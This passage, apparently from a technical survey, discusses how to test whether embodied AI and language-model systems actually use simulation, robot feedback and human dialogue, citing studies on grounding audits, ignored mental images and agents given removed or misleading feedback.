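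The weight each source deserves also depends on what it is good for. A careful trial should normally outweigh a simulation of the same trial. Workers are the final authority on whether a sore back counts as harm, but not on the friction of plastic film.

### Systems that use all three

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng et al., 2026) combines simulation, a real robot and correction by people. A user types a request such as "Clean up the table by putting everything in the box", and GPT-5.1 turns it into a sequence of movements for two robot arms. A physics engine shows what would happen, including whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside. The user rewrites the request or edits the movements until satisfied, then runs the plan on the real arms. The real run matters because the planner and the simulator both get the objects' locations from the same camera. If the camera misplaces a cup,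 the real gripper can miss it even when the simulation looks perfect.

In the experiment, 35 people each did one of three kitchen tasks with three versions of the system. One version hid the plan, another showed its main steps, and the full version let people inspect and edit everything. People felt more in control with the full version than with the hidden plan (ratings of 3.50 and 3.15), but the versions did not differ significantly in task success. All three included the simulation, the robot and the typed requests, so the experiment doesn't show what any of these contributed.

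Other systems combine two of the sources, or use something close to all three:

- *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) has a language model ask people clarifying questions, then runs the resulting plan on a real two-armed robot that can retry failed steps. It notes that many of these questions concern what the user wants, so a system that answered them itself would "silently override the user".
- Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, trained agents to predict the results of their actions by showing them what really followed in games and phone apps, without dialogue with people.
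- APRICOT, which the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes, asks users about their preferences and adapts its plans to the space available.

We found no study that compares a system using all three sources with versions that lack one of them. A full comparison would need eight versions, one for each combination of sources, including none. The kinds of mistake each version makes would be more informative than its overall success. In the warehouse, a system without dialogue with the workers should predict tipping just as well but overlook sore backs. A system without feedback from the robot should miss the damp cartons. If removing a source changes nothing, the system either wasn't using it or could get the same information elsewhere.

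### An audit for claims of grounding

Good performance doesn't show how a system achieved it. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose an audit that divides the matter into six questions:

1. Where did the mechanism that links symbols to meanings come from? The system may have learned it, a designer may have written it, or the auditor may have added it in order to take a measurement.
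2. Does each single symbol mean what it should?
3. Does each combination of symbols mean what it should?
4. Does the mechanism contribute to success now, and did training keep it for that reason?
5. How far do the meanings shift when something disturbs the system slightly?
6. Does the system build the meaning of a combination from its own meanings for the parts, and does this work for combinations it has never met?

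The auditor chooses the standard for "should". For a command to a robot, the standard could be whether it acts on the right object or in the right place. For "justice", it might be a community's norms or the inferences people draw from the word, and a system could meet one of these standards but not the other.

Quigley and Maynard tried the audit on a small network trained to follow commands on a 10-by-10 map. RED and BLUE name two landmarks, and each compass word means one unit in that direction. Red is at (8, 8), so RED NORTH means (8, 9). The network learned by trial and error from the six single words and six of the eight colour-and-direction commands. Answers within 0.5 units of the target counted as correct.

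The network's outputs were within 0.1 of the target for every individual word and every combination it had practised. Of the two withheld commands, it got BLUE EAST right and RED WEST wrong.

| RED WEST | Position | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (7, 8) | 0 |
| Sum of the network's own meanings for RED and WEST | (6.957, 7.893) | 0.115 |
| The network's answer | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

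The network's meanings for the two words were good enough that adding them would have given a correct answer, but it combined them wrongly. Similarly, if the warehouse system is wrong about "heavier boxes lower", it may still have sound concepts of "heavier" and "lower".

This result comes from one tiny network and two withheld commands, and it depends on the cutoff. Every command would pass if the limit were 0.6 units instead of 0.5. A version trained directly on the correct positions got both withheld commands right, but its answers to them were still much further from the sum of their parts than its answers to practised commands were. A correct answer to a new combination therefore doesn't prove that a system composed it in the expected way.

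To test whether the mechanism contributes to correct answers, Quigley and Maynard stopped the network from processing anything after the first word. Its score fell from seven of the eight commands to none. This shows that the network now relies on the mechanism. It doesn't show that training kept the mechanism *because* it led to correct answers, which is roughly what Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition for reference requires. Retraining with a reward that ignores direction might help settle this, but nobody has run that control.

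Corrupting a system at random can understate how fragile it is. In the robustness test, random disturbances of a fixed size to the network's internal state moved its answers by an average of 0.095 units. The worst disturbance of the same size moved them by 0.840, enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Mental images that hardly matter

As they reason, some recent models alternate between writing text and generating "mental images", blocks of numbers meant to represent a scene, as a kind of internal simulation. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, tested whether four such models use these images. They recorded 100 pieces of reasoning from each model, then deleted the images, replaced them with images from another problem, or shuffled their order. After each change, they measured how probable the model's original answer still was.

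Altering the images usually had little effect. Making the same changes to the written reasoning did more damage in most conditions. The images may still have helped by giving the model extra steps of computation, but their content made little difference.

Luo and colleagues trace this to training. Developers first reward the model for producing images that resemble useful pictures, and later only for producing the right text. Neither reward requires the model to use the images. If *y* is the text to be predicted, *c* is the question, picture and text so far, and *z* is a mental image, training is satisfied even when

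p(*y* | *c*, *z*) ≈ p(*y* | *c*),

which means that the image adds nothing to the prediction.

Their remedy, AnchorSim, makes ignoring the images costly. At each step the model predicts the next piece of text twice, once normally and once with its earlier mental images hidden. Training pushes the two predictions apart. On its own this could reward any difference, including a harmful one, so training also pulls the normal prediction towards that of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model that has seen the correct answer. Training minimises

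*D*(teacher, normal) − λ*D*(normal, images hidden),

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and λ sets how strongly to penalise ignoring the images.

In a further test, Luo and colleagues disturbed the first image and let the model redo everything after it. Before AnchorSim training, this changed 15 to 17 per cent of final answers and did not reduce accuracy. After training, it changed 29 to 37 per cent and reduced accuracy by up to 9 points. This is good evidence that the answers depend more on the image, although AnchorSim trains for nearly the same thing the test measures.

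The benefit for reasoning was smaller. Average accuracy on nine visual tests rose from 48.9 per cent for the original model to 59.7 per cent after ordinary training with mental images, and to 62.4 per cent after AnchorSim. So most of the 13.5-point gain came before the model learned to depend on its images.

Relying on misleading images can also do harm. In *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o use a world model that generated views from new camera positions. GPT-4o's average score on questions about photographs rose from 60.3 to 68.0 per cent, but its score on questions about moving objects fell from 85.0 to 69.6. Perhaps the generated views are a poor guide to how the objects themselves moved.

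### Remove, corrupt or delay the feedback

All these experiments suggest a general test. Change the feedback, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's conclusions change as they should. For the claim about boxes, the test could look like this:

| Change to the feedback | Appropriate response | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the robot's results | Less confidence about real cartons | The same confidence as before |
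| Falsely report that stable stacks fell | Doubt, and a request to repeat the trial | No change, or instant reversal |
| Delay the workers' objections until after the advice | Revised advice | The advice stands |
| Change the colour of the boxes | No change | A different conclusion |

Removing an input often shows that a system wasn't using it. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions completed 44.6 per cent of its test tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could tell the task from the image. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), robot models given gibberish instructions made nearly the same movements as before, and reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the object named in the instruction, the robots nearly always went for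 the original one.

Newer results are less stark. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced the success of all four models tested, though replacing only the nouns generally mattered less. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two current models reacted strongly to empty instructions and changes of direction, but much less to rephrasing or the names of absent objects. A designer would want rephrasing to have little effect, but would want a model to behave differently when the instruction names an absent object.

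Removing one input at a time can also understate how much a system relies on its inputs. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent that solved 91.8 per cent of new text games about household chores. It solved 74.6 per cent with every observation blank, and 83.6 per cent with a misleading list of available actions. With both inputs degraded, it solved 23.9 per cent.

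Giving a system corrupted feedback tests whether it can tell when to distrust that feedback. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents accurate tool results, misleading results, or none. They scored answers to questions by overlap with the correct answer, and arithmetic by the percentage correct.

| Agent and task | Accurate results | No results | Misleading results |
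|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions with a search tool | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, questions with a search tool | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

These agents, which are now old, clearly used the feedback, but they did far worse with false feedback than with none. If the search tool were entirely misleading on some questions and accurate on the rest, GPT-4o would do better without it once the misleading share passed about 21 per cent. The threshold for the weaker Qwen model is about 56 per cent, because it knew less without the tool. The damage was mostly reversible. Qwen scored 39.1 when it received a misleading result early but could get accurate ones later.

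Feedback can also change behaviour for the worse. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six small language models a record of an action that had just failed. This raised the probability that they would choose the failed action again, out of four options, from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, so the models were mainly copying the text of the action. Describing the failure without quoting the action removed about three-quarters of the effect. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model had to open a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. According to Gumaan's summary, making its observations worse raised its success rate to as much as 2.85 times the original, because it got stuck in fewer loops.

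Much larger models can get stuck too. *RoboQuest* (2026) gave current models a box locked by a chain of sliding bolts, sometimes with a cover that hid how the bolts blocked one another. With the cover on, a model had to learn the order by pulling bolts and observing what moved. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about as often with the cover (96.4 per cent) as without it (94.4). Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94.4 per cent without the cover to 36.8 with it, and in 12 of its 26 failed attempts it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. As in Chan and colleagues' physics laboratory, models did not always use the feedback available to them.

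Studies of delayed feedback are harder to find, but the household games offer a similar case. When an action failed without any message, the agent in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* usually carried on and found out only when a later action proved impossible. It still solved 87.3 per cent of the games, but took 7.4 extra steps per game. That is tolerable in a text game, but a robot that learns late that it never gripped the bottom box may already have stacked two more on top of it.

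A system could pass every version of this test and still be wrong, because the test measures how the system responds to feedback, not whether the feedback is true. For example, a system that follows a physics engine that leaves out air will be wrong about the two baseballs dropped from 50 metres.
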